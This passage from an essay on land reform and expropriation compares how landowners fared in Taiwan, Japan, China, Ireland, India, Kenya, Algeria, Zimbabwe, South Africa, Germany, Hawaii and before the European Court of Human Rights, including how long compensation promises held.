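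Across the island, the share of households that were tenants fell from 36.3 to 21.5 per cent. In the median township, the share owning all the land they farmed doubled from 32 to 64 per cent between 1950 and 1961.

South Korea's land reform, which followed a 1949 law, worked in much the same way. The government limited holdings, gave landlords bonds for their excess land and let tenants buy that land in instalments. War with the North broke out in 1950, and inflation and late payments destroyed much of the bonds' value. The war makes South Korea a poor test of whether land reform frightened other owners, because anyone deciding whether to build a factory in 1951 would have worried more about the war than about expropriation.

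### Whether farming improved

Between 1950 and 1961, Taiwan's rice yields rose by more than 40 per cent and its economy grew by over 7 per cent a year. Many scholars credit much of this to land reform. Kim and Wang tested this claim by comparing changes in about 250 townships.

They couldn't simply compare townships with more and less reform, because these also differed in other ways. The third stage, for example, transferred more land in places that already had more factories and better transport. They therefore looked for differences in reform that had little to do with a township's prospects. For the sale of public land, they used the share of land that Japanese owners had held in 1941. Before the reform, yields and tenancy had changed in similar ways in townships with more and less Japanese land. For the third stage, they compared the area in holdings of three to five hectares, just above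 the limit, with the area in holdings of two to three hectares. A township with more land just above the limit would lose more land, even if its farms were otherwise similar.

The sale of public land raised rice yields by about 6 per cent in the average township, roughly a sixth of the growth over the decade. Farmers on this land had been under contract to grow sugar cane. Once they owned it, many planted a second crop of rice instead.

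The break-up of private estates created far more new owners, but Kim and Wang couldn't distinguish its effect on rice yields from zero. The removal test predicts this result if Taiwan's landlords were idle, because the tenants had been doing the farming and continued after the landlords lost their claim to the rent. But the evidence is ambiguous, because the break-up also seems to have made farms smaller, which could have cancelled out a benefit from ownership.

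The estimate implies that the median farm in an average township shrank from about 0.5 hectares to about 0.2. That is a surprisingly large drop, since the law generally gave tenants land they already farmed. Dividing up jointly owned land may explain part of it. A farm of 0.2 hectares would produce about 480 kilograms of rice a year, too little to feed one adult. This may be why the third stage pushed women out of farming and into manufacturing, especially textiles.

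Kim and Wang think fertiliser and better rice varieties explain more of the growth in yields. Fertiliser use nearly doubled, from 0.235 to 0.437 tons per hectare, and American aid paid for much of it. They compare townships with one another, so they could miss benefits that the whole island shared, such as political stability.

Kitamura finds in *Tillers of Prosperity* that Japan's land reform led farmers to use more low-cost machinery and less family labour. More of their children moved to the cities, and farm incomes rose. Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, attributes the postwar growth in farming to other causes, possibly better technical knowledge and the return of supplies such as fertiliser. Ouchi adds that the small, scattered farms later held back the economy.

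The growth of Japan and Taiwan shows that taking land from one class did not frighten everyone else into giving up work and investment. But it doesn't rule out a moderate loss of confidence in property, because aid, fertiliser and recovery from the war could have outweighed the effects.

### Why the taking stopped with the landlords

One possible explanation is that other Japanese owners blamed the foreign occupation and expected it to leave. This is only partly convincing. *The historical basis of the agricultural land reform in Japan* (Noda 2005) finds that the Japanese government wrote a land reform law before the occupation ordered it to. The Supreme Court's majority also saw the reform as a continuation of Japanese policy, though they accepted that it would not have happened so quickly without Allied pressure. The occupation also broke up the zaibatsu, the large family-controlled business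 groups, so other owners had reason to worry too.

In Taiwan, the outsiders who carried out the land reform, the Nationalists, stayed. They ruled under martial law for forty years, and no court or parliament could have stopped them from taking the new owners' farms as Stalin had done. Their reason for the reform restrained them. *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025) describes the post-war reforms as a strategy for containing communism. The government wanted peasants to prefer private property to collective farms, and taking their land back would have defeated that purpose.

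The strategy seems to have worked. Chiang et al. find that land reform increased support for conservative parties and reduced support for socialists and communists in Japan, and increased support for the Nationalists in Taiwan. Survey evidence suggests that a desire for political stability influenced people who received land more than gratitude or a general belief in free markets did.

The new owners also had legal titles. In Japan, officials transferred about 30 million parcels, first to the state and then to the buyer, and made some 60 million entries in the land registers. A Russian peasant who took a landlord's meadow in 1917 did not become its owner, because the new government had abolished private ownership of land. A Japanese tenant who bought his field could not yet sell or mortgage it freely, but he owned it under the same law by which a shopkeeper owned property. The shopkeeper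 therefore had little reason to see him as a threat to private property.

Supporters of reform also made it easy to see landlords as a special case. *Significance of Land Reform* quotes a 1951 United Nations report saying that in many poor countries the landlord class "performs no useful social function". Other owners who accepted this description could approve of the seizures without fearing for their own property.

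This is a serious problem for Assadi's argument, because other owners in Japan and Taiwan could see where expropriation was likely to stop. That limit was fairly reliable, unlike the size limits in Peru, which the government lowered after six years. A landlord who warned in 1946 that the reform would make all property insecure would have been largely wrong, though he would still have lost his land.

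We can't tell which of these safeguards mattered most, because Japan, Taiwan and South Korea all faced communist rivals, relied on American support, and created many small owners at about the same time. Owners elsewhere could not assume that a government without these incentives would stop after expropriating one class.

### China takes the land back from its new owners

The Chinese Communists also began by giving landlords' fields to peasants. During their land reform, from 1946 to 1953, officials and village meetings labelled each household as landlord, rich peasant, middle peasant, poor peasant or labourer. They confiscated landlords' property without payment. Villagers denounced landlords at public meetings, and beat or killed many of them. Children inherited the labels, so a family could still suffer for having owned land after losing it.

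The peasants who gained land kept their farms only briefly. By the later 1950s the state had moved nearly all of them into collectives, much as Stalin had done in the Soviet Union. It returned farming to households only when the collectives broke up, beginning in the late 1970s.

At first, poor tenants in both China and Taiwan gained land at their landlords' expense. Whether they kept it depended on their rulers' aims. The Nationalists wanted a countryside of small owners, while the Communists regarded private farms as a step towards collective ones. A Chinese peasant could therefore have learned more about whether he would lose his land from the party's plans than from its treatment of the landlords.

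Even so, *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) found that almost half a century after the Communist and Cultural Revolutions, grandchildren of the pre-Communist elite earned 16 per cent more than people from other families and had over 11 per cent more years of schooling.

NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again*, a summary of the study, describes Huang, the founder of the retailer GOME Electronics. His father inherited nothing, had no formal education and made a poor living extracting persimmon oil. Huang collected trash as a child, won a place at a prestigious university and became one of the richest men in China. He is an extreme example, and the average advantage was far smaller.

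Alesina and his co-authors find that families passed on knowledge, skills and values, and that their kinship networks survived the revolutions. The families recovered in earnings and education, but they did not get their estates back. The comparison also excludes people whom the revolutions killed before they had children. The grandchildren did well because they could study, work and call on relatives for help. A family with nothing to pass on except rent would not have had these advantages.

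## Whether guarantees to owners last: the end of empires

Japanese landlords with bonds and Chinese peasants with plots of land both depended on a government keeping its promises. Owners face the same problem whenever an empire withdraws, because the departing rulers often obtain promises for the landowners they leave behind. These promises have lasted anywhere from months to generations.

### Ireland: paying the landlord first

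In nineteenth-century Ireland, most farmers rented from a small landed elite, largely Protestant and loyal to Britain. Tenants fought the landlords with boycotts and rent strikes from 1879, and in 1881 Parliament let special courts fix rents. From 1885 the British state lent tenants money to buy their farms. The Wyndham Act of 1903 made these sales attractive to both landlords and tenants.

Suppose a tenant paid £100 a year in rent and agreed to buy his farm for £2,400, or 24 years' rent. The state lent him the whole price, and he repaid the loan with interest by paying 3¼ per cent of the price each year for 68½ years. His yearly payment fell at once to £78, and his family would eventually own the farm. The landlord received the £2,400 in cash plus a 12 per cent bonus from the taxpayer, or £2,688 in all. Invested at 3½ per cent, this would bring him £94 a year, with no rents to collect. The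 landlord gave up little income and the tenant saved about a fifth of his rent, because the British government could borrow far more cheaply than an Irish farmer and was willing to pay the bonus.

Tenants had bought or agreed to buy most Irish farmland by the First World War. During the fighting of 1919 to 1923, republicans burned well over a hundred country houses, but they could not take back money that landlords had already invested in London. Landlords who had not sold did worse, because in 1923 the new Irish state made the sale of the remaining tenanted land compulsory and paid for it in bonds.

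In 1932 Éamon de Valera's government broke Ireland's promise to keep passing the farmers' repayments on to Britain, which retaliated with duties on Irish cattle. The two countries settled in 1938 for a single payment of £10 million, a fraction of what was outstanding. The British treasury bore the loss. The landlords had received their money decades earlier and no longer depended on the Irish government.

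### India: two constitutional guarantees

The zamindars of Bengal and Bihar, landlords who collected revenue from the peasants and passed part of it to the state, had one of the most generous guarantees in any empire. In 1793 the East India Company fixed their tax permanently, so as rents rose, they kept the difference. The British upheld the guarantee for a century and a half because they relied on the zamindars for revenue and political support.

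Independent India's constitution of 1950 also protected property, but the governing Congress party had promised to abolish the zamindars. Bihar's law paid them from twenty times their net yearly income for the smallest estates down to three times for the largest. A zamindar with an income of 500 rupees would receive 10,000, while one with 200,000 would receive 600,000. If the larger owner earned 3 per cent interest on that sum, his yearly income would fall to 18,000, a loss of 91 per cent.

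In March 1951 the High Court at Patna struck the law down because it treated owners unequally. Within three months Parliament passed the First Amendment, which shielded such laws from challenge and listed thirteen of them in a new schedule to the constitution. Parliament was then the same assembly that had written the guarantee, and the constitution had been in force for less than seventeen months. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment that October.

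India's princes had a more specific promise. Between 1947 and 1949 they merged their states with India, and in return most received a privy purse, a tax-free yearly payment that the constitution guaranteed. By 1970 the purses cost roughly 50 million rupees a year, a very small part of the national budget, but Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to end them. Several princes had entered politics against her party.

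A bill to abolish the purses narrowly failed in the upper house in September 1970. The government then had the president withdraw recognition from every prince by executive order, which would have ended the payments without an amendment. The Supreme Court ruled in December that he had no such power. Gandhi called an election, won a large majority, and abolished the purses by constitutional amendment in December 1971.

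The court had done what the princes could reasonably ask of it, and this gained them about a year. They had handed over their territory at the start in exchange for a stream of payments, so by 1971 they had nothing left to withhold. Irish landlords, by contrast, gave up their land only when they were paid.

### Kenya, Egypt and Algeria

Britain tried something close to the Irish method in Kenya. European settlers held much of the best highland farmland, and British forces had spent most of the 1950s suppressing the Mau Mau uprising, in which land was a central grievance. In the early 1960s, Britain and the World Bank financed the purchase of about a million acres, and settlement schemes divided the land among African families. Settlers who sold could take their money abroad.

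After independence, Kenya's government kept buying settler farms and did not confiscate those that remained. Many large farms passed undivided to ministers, officials and businessmen, who then had good reason to defend their titles. But many landless Kenyans received nothing, and the new smallholders had to repay loans for land that they believed settlers had stolen from their families.

In Egypt, the government that took the land also promised to pay for it. The army officers who overthrew King Farouk in July 1952 limited private holdings to 200 feddans, or about 84 hectares, within two months. Albertus uses Egypt as one of the cases for his theory that rulers with no ties to the landed elite take its land. The state confiscated the royal family's estates and gave other owners long-term government bonds. It later cut the interest and lengthened the term, and in 1964 it cancelled the remaining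 debt. Nobody outside Egypt had guaranteed the bonds, and the former owners had no political power.

In March 1962, France and the Algerian nationalists reached a treaty-like agreement at Évian under which Europeans who stayed in Algeria would keep their property, and Algeria would not expropriate anyone without fair compensation. Nearly a million Europeans lived there, but most left within months amid killings by both nationalist and settler gunmen. Farm workers occupied the empty estates. In March 1963 the new government declared these estates vacant property under workers' management, and in October it nationalised the remaining settler farms.

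The guarantee lasted about eighteen months. It covered the owners' property, but they still felt unsafe and fled. Their absence then became the legal ground for taking their land, as it had for the émigrés in France. The French government could have cut off aid, but it wanted access to Saharan oil and test sites more than the return of the farms. It eventually compensated the settlers for part of their losses.

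### Zimbabwe: the ten-year promise

Zimbabwe is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the view that usefulness protects owners. Its white commercial farmers ran large, mechanised businesses. According to ABC Color's *Zimbabue pagó cerca de 521 millones de dólares a granjeros blancos* (2026), they were key to the farm economy until 2000, growing tobacco for export along with flowers and other horticultural crops.

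When British-ruled Rhodesia became Zimbabwe in 1980, a few thousand white landowners held most of the country's best farmland. Under the Lancaster House agreement of 1979, which ended the war over white rule, the government could buy land from willing sellers. It could also force owners to sell underused land for resettlement, but it had to pay promptly and let them take the money abroad. For ten years, changing these protections required a unanimous vote in the lower house, where whites at first had a fifth of the seats.

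The government kept to these terms. Britain helped pay for land, but gave much less than Zimbabwe's leaders said they had been led to expect. By 1990 the government had resettled about 50,000 of the 162,000 families it had aimed to resettle. That December, eight months after the protection ran out, it amended the constitution to allow compulsory purchase of any farmland at prices the courts could not review. But it did not seize land on a large scale in the 1990s, when it was borrowing heavily from abroad and confiscation would have alarmed its lenders.

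In 1997 a new British government denied any special responsibility for paying for land in Zimbabwe. In February 2000 Zimbabwean voters rejected a draft constitution that would have allowed the state to take farms without paying for the land itself. It was President Robert Mugabe's first national defeat, and the Movement for Democratic Change, a new opposition party with support among white farmers and their workers, looked capable of winning the coming election. Within weeks, war veterans and ruling party supporters were occupying farms. The Supreme Court ruled against the seizures, but the government forced out the chief justice, and a court with new members approved them in 2001. A constitutional amendment in 2005 barred owners from challenging seizures in court.

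### Why productive farmers were worth removing

Davies and colleagues model land reform by a ruler who faces a democratic challenger, using Mugabe and this opposition as their example. In the model, each person weighs what they would gain or lose under democracy against their loyalty to the ruler, which can be positive or negative. If the average holding yields 10, a peasant whose land yields 4 would gain 6 under a democracy that shared all income equally, so he backs the opposition unless his loyalty is worth more than 6 to him. If the ruler gives him land yielding another 4, he would gain only 2 from democracy and might change sides. The ruler could instead give the same land to an official whose land already yields 12. The official would then lose 6 under democracy rather than 2, so he would defend the ruler more firmly.

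The ruler's choice depends on whose support counts for more. An official with access to the army or the ministries may have far more influence than a peasant, and loyalty also spreads within groups. Davies and colleagues find that the more unequal landholding already is, the more likely an autocrat's land reform is to make it worse. They add that the term "landed elite" in Zimbabwe should now refer to the black landholders who took over some of the big farms.

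The actual outcome was more mixed than the model's most striking result. The programme gave small plots to well over 100,000 families, and larger farms, under the A2 scheme, to a much smaller group that included many officials and officers. Both kinds of grant won the ruler support. That support mattered more to him than white farmers' skill, because he needed votes and loyal officers more urgently than he needed tobacco.

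Zimbabwe's tobacco crop fell from about 237 million kilograms in 2000 to under 50 million in 2008, and food production fell too. Drought, price controls and hyperinflation would have damaged any farm, so the seizures were not the only cause. The tobacco crop later passed its old level, with small growers producing much of it, often on contract to merchants who supplied seed and credit. The white farmers were not idle by the removal test, because output fell when they left and others took most of two decades to replace their output.

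Tawney's followers could reply that producing tobacco is not a public function. White farmers had lost control of the government in 1980, and most Zimbabweans saw their land titles as the proceeds of conquest. The case therefore damages Tocqueville's version of the theory less than Mill's, under which an owner who improved the land should have been fairly safe. But many farmers had bought their land after independence, when the law required sellers to offer it to the government first, and they lost it just as the heirs of the original settlers did.

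Zimbabwe also gives some support to Assadi's prediction that seizing property wrecks an economy. Kallie Kriel, head of the South African Afrikaner campaign group AfriForum, similarly told The Citizen (*High Court showdown*, 2026) that the seizures harmed everyone, including the poor, and drove millions of Zimbabweans abroad. But the damage did not stop the government, because it mostly hurt people who had not made the decision. Mugabe stayed in power until the army removed him in 2017.

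### What Zimbabwe has paid

In 2020 Zimbabwe's government agreed to pay $3.5 billion to about 4,000 former farmers. According to The Zimbabwean's *White Zimbabwean Farmers Reportedly Return 25 Years After Mugabe Seizures* (2026), this covers improvements such as buildings and irrigation but not the land itself. A smaller group, whose farms were covered by investment treaties between Zimbabwe and their home countries, can also claim for the land under the constitution.

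| | Farms under investment treaties | Other farms |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner can claim for | Land and improvements | Improvements only |
| Size of the settlement | $130.5 million for 93 farms | $3.5 billion for about 4,000 farmers |
| Form of payment | Money from the national budget | 1 per cent in cash, 99 per cent in bonds |
| Paid by August or September 2026 | $40 million | $12.6 million in cash and about $500 million in bonds |

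The treaty farmers have therefore received about 31 per cent of their claims in cash, and the other farmers less than half of 1 per cent. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Pays U.S.$40m in Compensation to BIPPA-Protected Former White Farmers* (2026) reports that the government has paid 16 treaty claims in full and 77 in part. Dutch owners, with 44 of the farms, have received about half the money. The government has set aside another $20 million for 2026 and plans to pay the last $70.5 million in 2027 and 2028, according to The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe allocates further US$30 million*.

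The treaties did not prevent the seizures, but they let the owners sue outside Zimbabwe, and a group of Dutch farmers won an award at the World Bank's arbitration centre in 2009. Most farmers covered by the treaties were still waiting for full payment 25 years after the seizures began.

For everyone else, "paid" mostly means that the government has issued a new promise. The bonds are in US dollars, run for between two and ten years, and bear 2 per cent interest. Suppose an owner has an approved claim of $100, receives $1 in cash and $99 in ten-year bonds, and could earn 10 per cent a year on other investments of similar risk. The package is worth

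$$1+\sum_{t=1}^{10}\frac{1.98}{1.10^{t}}+\frac{99}{1.10^{10}}\approx \$51$$

With two-year bonds it would be worth about $86. Both figures assume the government pays on time, but it has been in default to foreign lenders since 1999. If the soil made up half of a farm's value, a claim for the other half, paid in ten-year bonds, would return about a quarter of the farm's value, before any allowance for the wait.

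The published totals also conflict. The Zimbabwe Mail says the government has issued $716.8 million in bonds for the first $724 million of claims. In September the government's spokesman put the bond total at $508 million, and ABC Color reports that 623 farmers had benefited, about one in six of those the agreement covers. Some of the larger sum may be bonds that farmers have yet to accept. The deputy finance minister, quoted in New Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe’s payments to former white farmers reach $508million* (2026), said farmers received payments after they "had accepted and subscribed to the bonds".

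The government is paying because it wants to borrow abroad again. Settling with the farmers is part of its negotiations with creditors, who have more power over it than the farmers do. This protects the former owners indirectly, as long as the creditors continue to care about them.

Some farmers have returned without getting their land back. The Zimbabwean, citing another outlet, reports that about 400 white farmers now work through joint ventures with black holders of land grants, and that another 400 never left but gave up part of their holdings. A2 grant-holders have roughly 8,000 agreements with commercial operators. Some operators are the children of farmers who lost their land, and a few farm their parents' former fields.

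The old owners' knowledge earned them a place as operators but did not restore their land titles. The idle owner is now the grant-holder who leases out his farm and puts nothing into it. So far he looks safer than the productive white farmer was in 2000, probably partly because of his connections to the ruling party.

### South Africa's Expropriation Act

Black South Africans lost most of the country's land under colonial rule and apartheid. The constitution of 1996, which followed a negotiated end to white rule, protects owners against arbitrary seizure and also commits the state to land reform. Compensation must be "just and equitable", and market value is only one of five factors that courts must weigh, along with others such as how the owner acquired the property and how much the state invested in it. Unlike the Lancaster House protections, this guarantee has no expiry date, though two-thirds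 of the National Assembly can change it. An attempt in 2021 to more explicitly allow expropriation without compensation fell well short of that majority.

South Africa's *Expropriation Act, 2024* works within the existing clause. The state must first try to buy the property on reasonable terms and give notice that it intends to expropriate. Either side can ask a court to set the compensation. The state can take possession while the amount is in dispute unless a court orders otherwise, so an owner may lose the land well before he is paid, though interest accrues in the meantime.

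Under section 12(3), paying nothing "may be just and equitable" when the state takes land in the public interest. The Act gives four examples:

- land that nobody is using, whose owner mainly wants to profit from a rise in its price;
- land that a public body received free and does not need;
- land that the owner has abandoned;
- land worth no more than what the state has invested in it or paid in subsidies.

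The first example on the South African list comes close to making idleness a legal ground for confiscation, but the test is whether the land is used, not whether the owner works. It does not cover a landlord who has never visited his farm and lives on the rent, because he is using the land to generate income. A speculator who leaves a field empty could lose it without compensation. Japan's reform, by contrast, took every rented field from absentee owners, however well their tenants farmed. But the South African list is only illustrative, and a court could approve nil compensation in other circumstances.

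The Act is not yet in force. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed it on 22 December 2024 and the government published it a month later (Ngcukaitobi, 2025, *Expropriation Act*), but it takes effect only on a date the president chooses. He had not chosen one by the middle of 2026, according to Moonstone's *SCA's property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law*.

AfriForum, the Institute of Race Relations and the Democratic Alliance (DA) have asked the Western Cape High Court to strike down all or part of the Act. Part of the DA's case is that fewer than five provincial delegations lawfully voted for the bill in the upper house, when the constitution requires five, according to SABC News' *DA challenges legality of Expropriation Act in W. Cape High Court* (2026). AfriForum wants the court to remove the sections on nil compensation. According to the Sunday Times (2026), the president's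 lawyer replied that the Act creates no new power, because the constitutional standard could already result in no compensation in exceptional cases.

The court heard the case for five days in August 2026 and then postponed it to later in the year, so nobody yet knows whether section 12(3) will survive. The Daily Friend, which belongs to the Institute of Race Relations (IRR), quotes Gabriel Crouse as saying that the judges put tough questions to the state's advocates. Crouse is the executive director of IRR Legal, which helped bring the challenge, so his impression is a poor guide to the result.

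The DA also sits in the governing coalition, and one of its members, Dean Macpherson, is the minister who would have to apply the Act. He took no side in the case and told the court he would abide by its decision. Bandla (2026), in *Macpherson quizzed about failure to file papers in Expropriation case*, reports that one judge suspected his neutrality "might be a political decision". Unlike Mugabe's government in 2000, South Africa's government thus depends partly on a party that many landowners support.

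The courts have also restrained the state under the older law. A company bought land near Bronkhorstspruit in 2006, hundreds of people settled on it unlawfully, and the company won an eviction order that required the city of Tshwane to rehouse them. The city tried to expropriate the land instead. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal ruled that the city had named no law that allowed this and was really trying to avoid the eviction order. Paul Mudau, a law professor quoted by Moonstone, thinks the city might have done better under the Housing Act. The dispute had lasted many years, and the owner won because the city used the wrong power.

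The two sides disagree about which owners the Act threatens. The DA's leader, Geordin Hill-Lewis, told The Citizen that it threatened every family's home and every worker's pension. If people believe him, the large landowners gain millions of allies, which is how Assadi expects property to be defended. The Act's four examples make such an alliance less likely, because few people own a vacant plot for speculation and most can assume the clause will never apply to them.

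### What the lasting arrangements shared

The table sets the promises side by side.

| Promise | Who could enforce it | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1903: full price in cash | The seller, who kept the land until he was paid | Fulfilled at each sale | Nothing |
| Bengal and Bihar, 1793: tax fixed for ever | The British government of India | About 160 years | Independence and the amendment of 1951 |
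| India, 1950: privy purses | The Supreme Court | 21 years | An election and an amendment |
| Egypt, 1952: compensation bonds | Nobody outside the government | 12 years at most | Cancellation by the same government |
| Kenya, early 1960s: purchase at agreed prices | British and World Bank lenders | No general seizure of settler farms followed | Nothing |
| Algeria, 1962: settlers keep their property | France, through aid | About 18 months | Flight, then nationalisation |
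| Zimbabwe, 1980: no forced sale without full payment | White members of parliament; the courts | Ten years in law, twenty in practice | Expiry, then a threat to the ruler |
| South Africa, 1996: just and equitable compensation | The courts | Still in force | Nothing so far |

Ireland and Kenya stand out because the money to pay the owners came from outside the country, so the new state did not have to choose between paying landlords and paying for schools. The owners could leave and take the proceeds abroad, beyond the new state's reach. The buyers defended the settlement at home because they stood to lose their farms if it collapsed.

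Ireland and Kenya are only two cases, and both had other advantages. Britain still governed Ireland while most of the sales took place, and Jomo Kenyatta's government in Kenya was friendly to private property for its own reasons. Zimbabwe also had some British money, and sellers could take their proceeds abroad, but there wasn't enough money to buy out most owners, or to create a large class of buyers, before the political crisis came. The farmers who sold in the 1980s and left probably did much better than those who trusted the guarantee and built dams.

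In Ireland and Kenya, the owners who did best were mostly those who gave up their land. None of these arrangements clearly shows a separate, politically weak class keeping its land for generations because of a promise. The Bengal settlement comes closest, but it lasted only as long as the empire that made it.

Zimbabwe's ten-year clause postponed the conflict. Rulers who had just won a war over land bought it at market prices for a decade, which they would hardly have done otherwise. The second decade of peace owed more to the government's need for foreign loans than to the clause. But the clause's known end date may also have slowed land sales, since a government that expected cheaper terms after 1990 could wait, and owners who felt secure had less reason to sell.

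The value of such a promise depends on how far ahead the owner looks. Suppose a farm earns the same amount every year and the owner expects to lose it without compensation when the promise ends. If he discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, a ten-year promise protects 61 per cent of what permanent ownership would be worth to him, and a twenty-year promise protects 85 per cent. At 3 per cent, which suits a family planning for its grandchildren, the figures are only 26 and 45 per cent.

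## What courts and constitutions protect: from the German princes to British freeholders

Most promises made to landowners at the end of empires depended on governments that could change their minds. Owners are better protected in countries where general rules bind the rulers and courts can enforce them. Former German princes, a Hawaiian charity and London's great landlords have all gone to court in such countries. They usually got some property or money but seldom stopped a legislature that was determined to act.

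### Germany votes on its princes

The revolution of November 1918 ended the rule of Germany's royal houses but did not settle who owned their property. State governments seized it, then spent years arguing over which estates had belonged to the families and which to the crown. The disputed land covered 55 per cent of Mecklenburg-Strelitz, a very small state. The constitution of 1919 allowed expropriation only by law, in the public interest and with reasonable compensation. The judges were mostly monarchists and tended to side with the princes. In 1925 the highest court struck down a law confiscating the lands of the Duke of Saxe-Coburg and Gotha, and he got back property worth 37 million gold marks.

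The Communists then proposed taking all the princes' property without payment, and the Social Democrats reluctantly joined them in forcing a referendum. On 20 June 1926 about 14.5 million people, or 36 per cent of the electorate, voted for confiscation, and 0.6 million voted against. The proposal failed because President Hindenburg and the government had decided that it would change the constitution and therefore needed the support of half of all eligible voters, or about 20 million people.

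Opponents told their supporters to stay at home, since an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. That largely destroyed the secrecy of the ballot, because anyone who went to vote was probably voting yes. East of the Elbe, large farmers threatened workers who took part.

Assadi's argument about precedent was central to the campaign. The main nationalist party warned that after the princes' property, the state would take the carpenter's workshop and the labourer's savings book. A Communist deputy in Hesse agreed that this was only a short step and hoped people would take it. Yet confiscation won nearly four million more votes than the two workers' parties had received in the 1924 election. Groups representing people ruined by the recent hyperinflation recommended voting yes. Their members had already lost their savings, so they had little reason to think that protecting the princes'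 property would keep their own safe.

Prussia settled with its former royal family, the Hohenzollerns, that October. The family kept about 96,000 hectares and the state took about 63,000. The historian Ulrich Schüren thinks the failed referendum made a compromise easier. Across Germany, 26 such agreements usually gave the states the palaces and gardens, which cost money to maintain, and left the families the forests and farmland, which produced income. The princes had lost their public function in 1918, and the settlements left many of them living on rents.

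These agreements protected the princes only while the German state could enforce them. After 1945 the Soviet occupation authorities confiscated estates of more than 100 hectares in eastern Germany, and the Hohenzollerns lost their land there. After reunification in 1990 the family sought compensation and the return of works of art. German law denied compensation if the former owner had substantially supported the Nazis, so lawyers and historians argued for years about how much the last crown prince had helped Hitler.

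The family dropped its lawsuits in 2023 and settled two years later, according to The New World's *Germansplaining the House of Hohenzollern*. The disputed objects now belong to a charitable foundation and stay in museums, Hickley (2025) reports in *Family of Prussian kings settles century-old dispute with Germany over royal treasures*. There are 27,000 of them according to The Local's *Germany and last kaiser's heirs agree to keep treasures on display* (2025), but about 3,000 according to the broadcaster DW. The public sector appoints six of the charitable foundation's trustees and the family appoints three, according to the Prussian Cultural Heritage Foundation's *SPK Board of Trustees approves agreement* (2025). The family also gave up most of its financial claims, including compensation for confiscated palaces, The Berliner reports in *Germany settles decade long Hohenzollern dispute*.

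### Hawaii's landlords and "public use"

The United States Constitution lets the government take private property only for "public use" and with just compensation. In the 1960s the federal and state governments owned about 49 per cent of Hawaii's land, and 72 private owners held another 47 per cent. Many families owned their houses but rented the land under them, because the large owners preferred leasing to selling. In 1967 the state legislature passed a law that let a state agency force landowners to sell it the land under these houses, which it could then sell to the people living there. Landowners would receive fair market value, which a court would set if the two sides could not agree.

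The trustees of the Bishop Estate, one of the largest owners, argued that taking land from one private person to give to another could not be a public use. A federal appeals court agreed, but in *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It held that the public did not have to use the land, as long as the taking was rationally related to a conceivable public purpose. Breaking up a land oligopoly was such a purpose, and the judges would not second-guess whether the law was a good way to do it.

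Unlike a typical rentier, the Bishop Estate used its rent to fund schools for Hawaiian children, the purpose for which a Hawaiian princess had left the land. Paying for teaching is one of the clearest public functions an owner can perform, but it made no difference to the ruling. The constitution guaranteed the trustees a fair price, which they could invest to keep running the schools, but not the right to remain landlords.

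### The European test

Owners in most of Europe can rely on Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. It protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions but lets a state take property in the public interest under conditions set by law. An owner who loses in the national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

The judges ask three questions:

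1. Was the taking lawful? The state needs a legal basis for it, with rules clear enough for owners to foresee what might happen.
2. Was it in the public interest? The judges accept the legislature's view unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation".
3. Did it strike a fair balance between the community and the owner? It fails this test if the owner has to bear an "individual and excessive burden".

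The leading case is *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), brought by trustees of the Duke of Westminster's estate. In England, the buyer of a long lease pays a large sum at the start to live in a house for, say, 99 years, and also pays for repairs and a usually small ground rent. When the lease ends, the landlord gets the house and any improvements without paying for them. A 1967 law gave many leaseholders the right to buy the freehold, which is permanent ownership of the house and land. Lawyers call this purchase enfranchisement.

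The trustees complained about 80 such purchases in Belgravia, an expensive part of London. In 28 of them, the tenant paid only for the site, because Parliament had decided that the land morally belonged to the landlord but the building belonged to the tenant, who had already paid for it. In the other 52, a later law for more valuable houses required the tenant to pay the landlord for the house as well.

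The trustees lost. The High Court's *Arc Time Freehold Income Authorised Fund and others v Secretary of State* (2025), a ruling on more recent leasehold reforms, sets out the Strasbourg court's reasoning in detail. The judges held that a compulsory transfer between private people can serve the public interest if it makes their relationship fairer. They thought Parliament could reasonably believe the leasehold system was unjust, even though others could reasonably disagree. Owners should normally receive an amount reasonably related to the property's value, but a reform aimed at social justice could justify paying less than the market price.

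The court also rejected the trustees' complaint that no independent body had the power to decide whether a particular tenant deserved to buy. A landlord could dispute the price under the statutory formula, but he could not keep the house by showing that he had been a good landlord or that his tenant was rich.

### How little a state can pay

How much the state must pay depends heavily on why it wants the property. An owner who loses a single plot to a road should normally receive full market value, but a state that is reforming a whole system of ownership can pay much less. In an English case about a nationalised bank, Lord Justice Laws explained that a government may want to redistribute wealth, and that paying full value could defeat this aim. Landlords who received full value for their land, for example, would be as rich as before.

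An owner who loses one field to a new road has stronger protection than a landed elite that loses its estates to a land reform. Courts allow the lowest compensation in general reforms, which are what members of such an elite have most reason to fear.

But there is a limit. The cases that the High Court reviews give a rough idea of where it lies.

| Case | What the state did | What the owner received | Strasbourg's view of the amount |
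|---|---|---|---|
| *Papachelas v. Greece* | Took land for a road | 3 per cent less than market value | Enough, though the owners won on another point |
| *Scordino v. Italy* | Took land for housing | Less than half of market value | Too little |
| *James v. United Kingdom* | Let leaseholders buy their homes | In some cases, the value of the site but not the house | Enough |
| *Broniowski v. Poland* | Limited payments owed for lost property | 2 per cent of what the applicant was entitled to | Too little |
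| *Urbárska v. Slovakia* | Transferred land to its users | A price below 3 per cent of market value, and other land worth a third | Too little |

These cases leave open a wide range of compensation between a few per cent and full value. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the payment to the country's post-war landlords in 1953. The landlords might well have won in Strasbourg, because inflation left some of them with only a few per cent of their land's value. But judges could also have accepted a payment far below the market price.

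The Strasbourg court also reviews laws that leave owners their land but limit what they can earn from it. In *Lindheim v. Norway* (2012), landowners successfully challenged a law that let homeowners extend their ground leases indefinitely at annual rents of less than 0.25 per cent of the land's value. Norway then passed a new law that let rents rise to 2 per cent of the land's value, subject to a ceiling. The landlords in the next case, *Karibu Foundation v. Norway*, lost even though the ceiling still limited their rent to about 0.6 per cent.

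On a plot worth £100,000, the rent at issue was less than £250 a year in the first case and roughly £600 in the second. The landowners had won a higher rent, but not the right to charge a market rent or to get their land back when the lease ran out.

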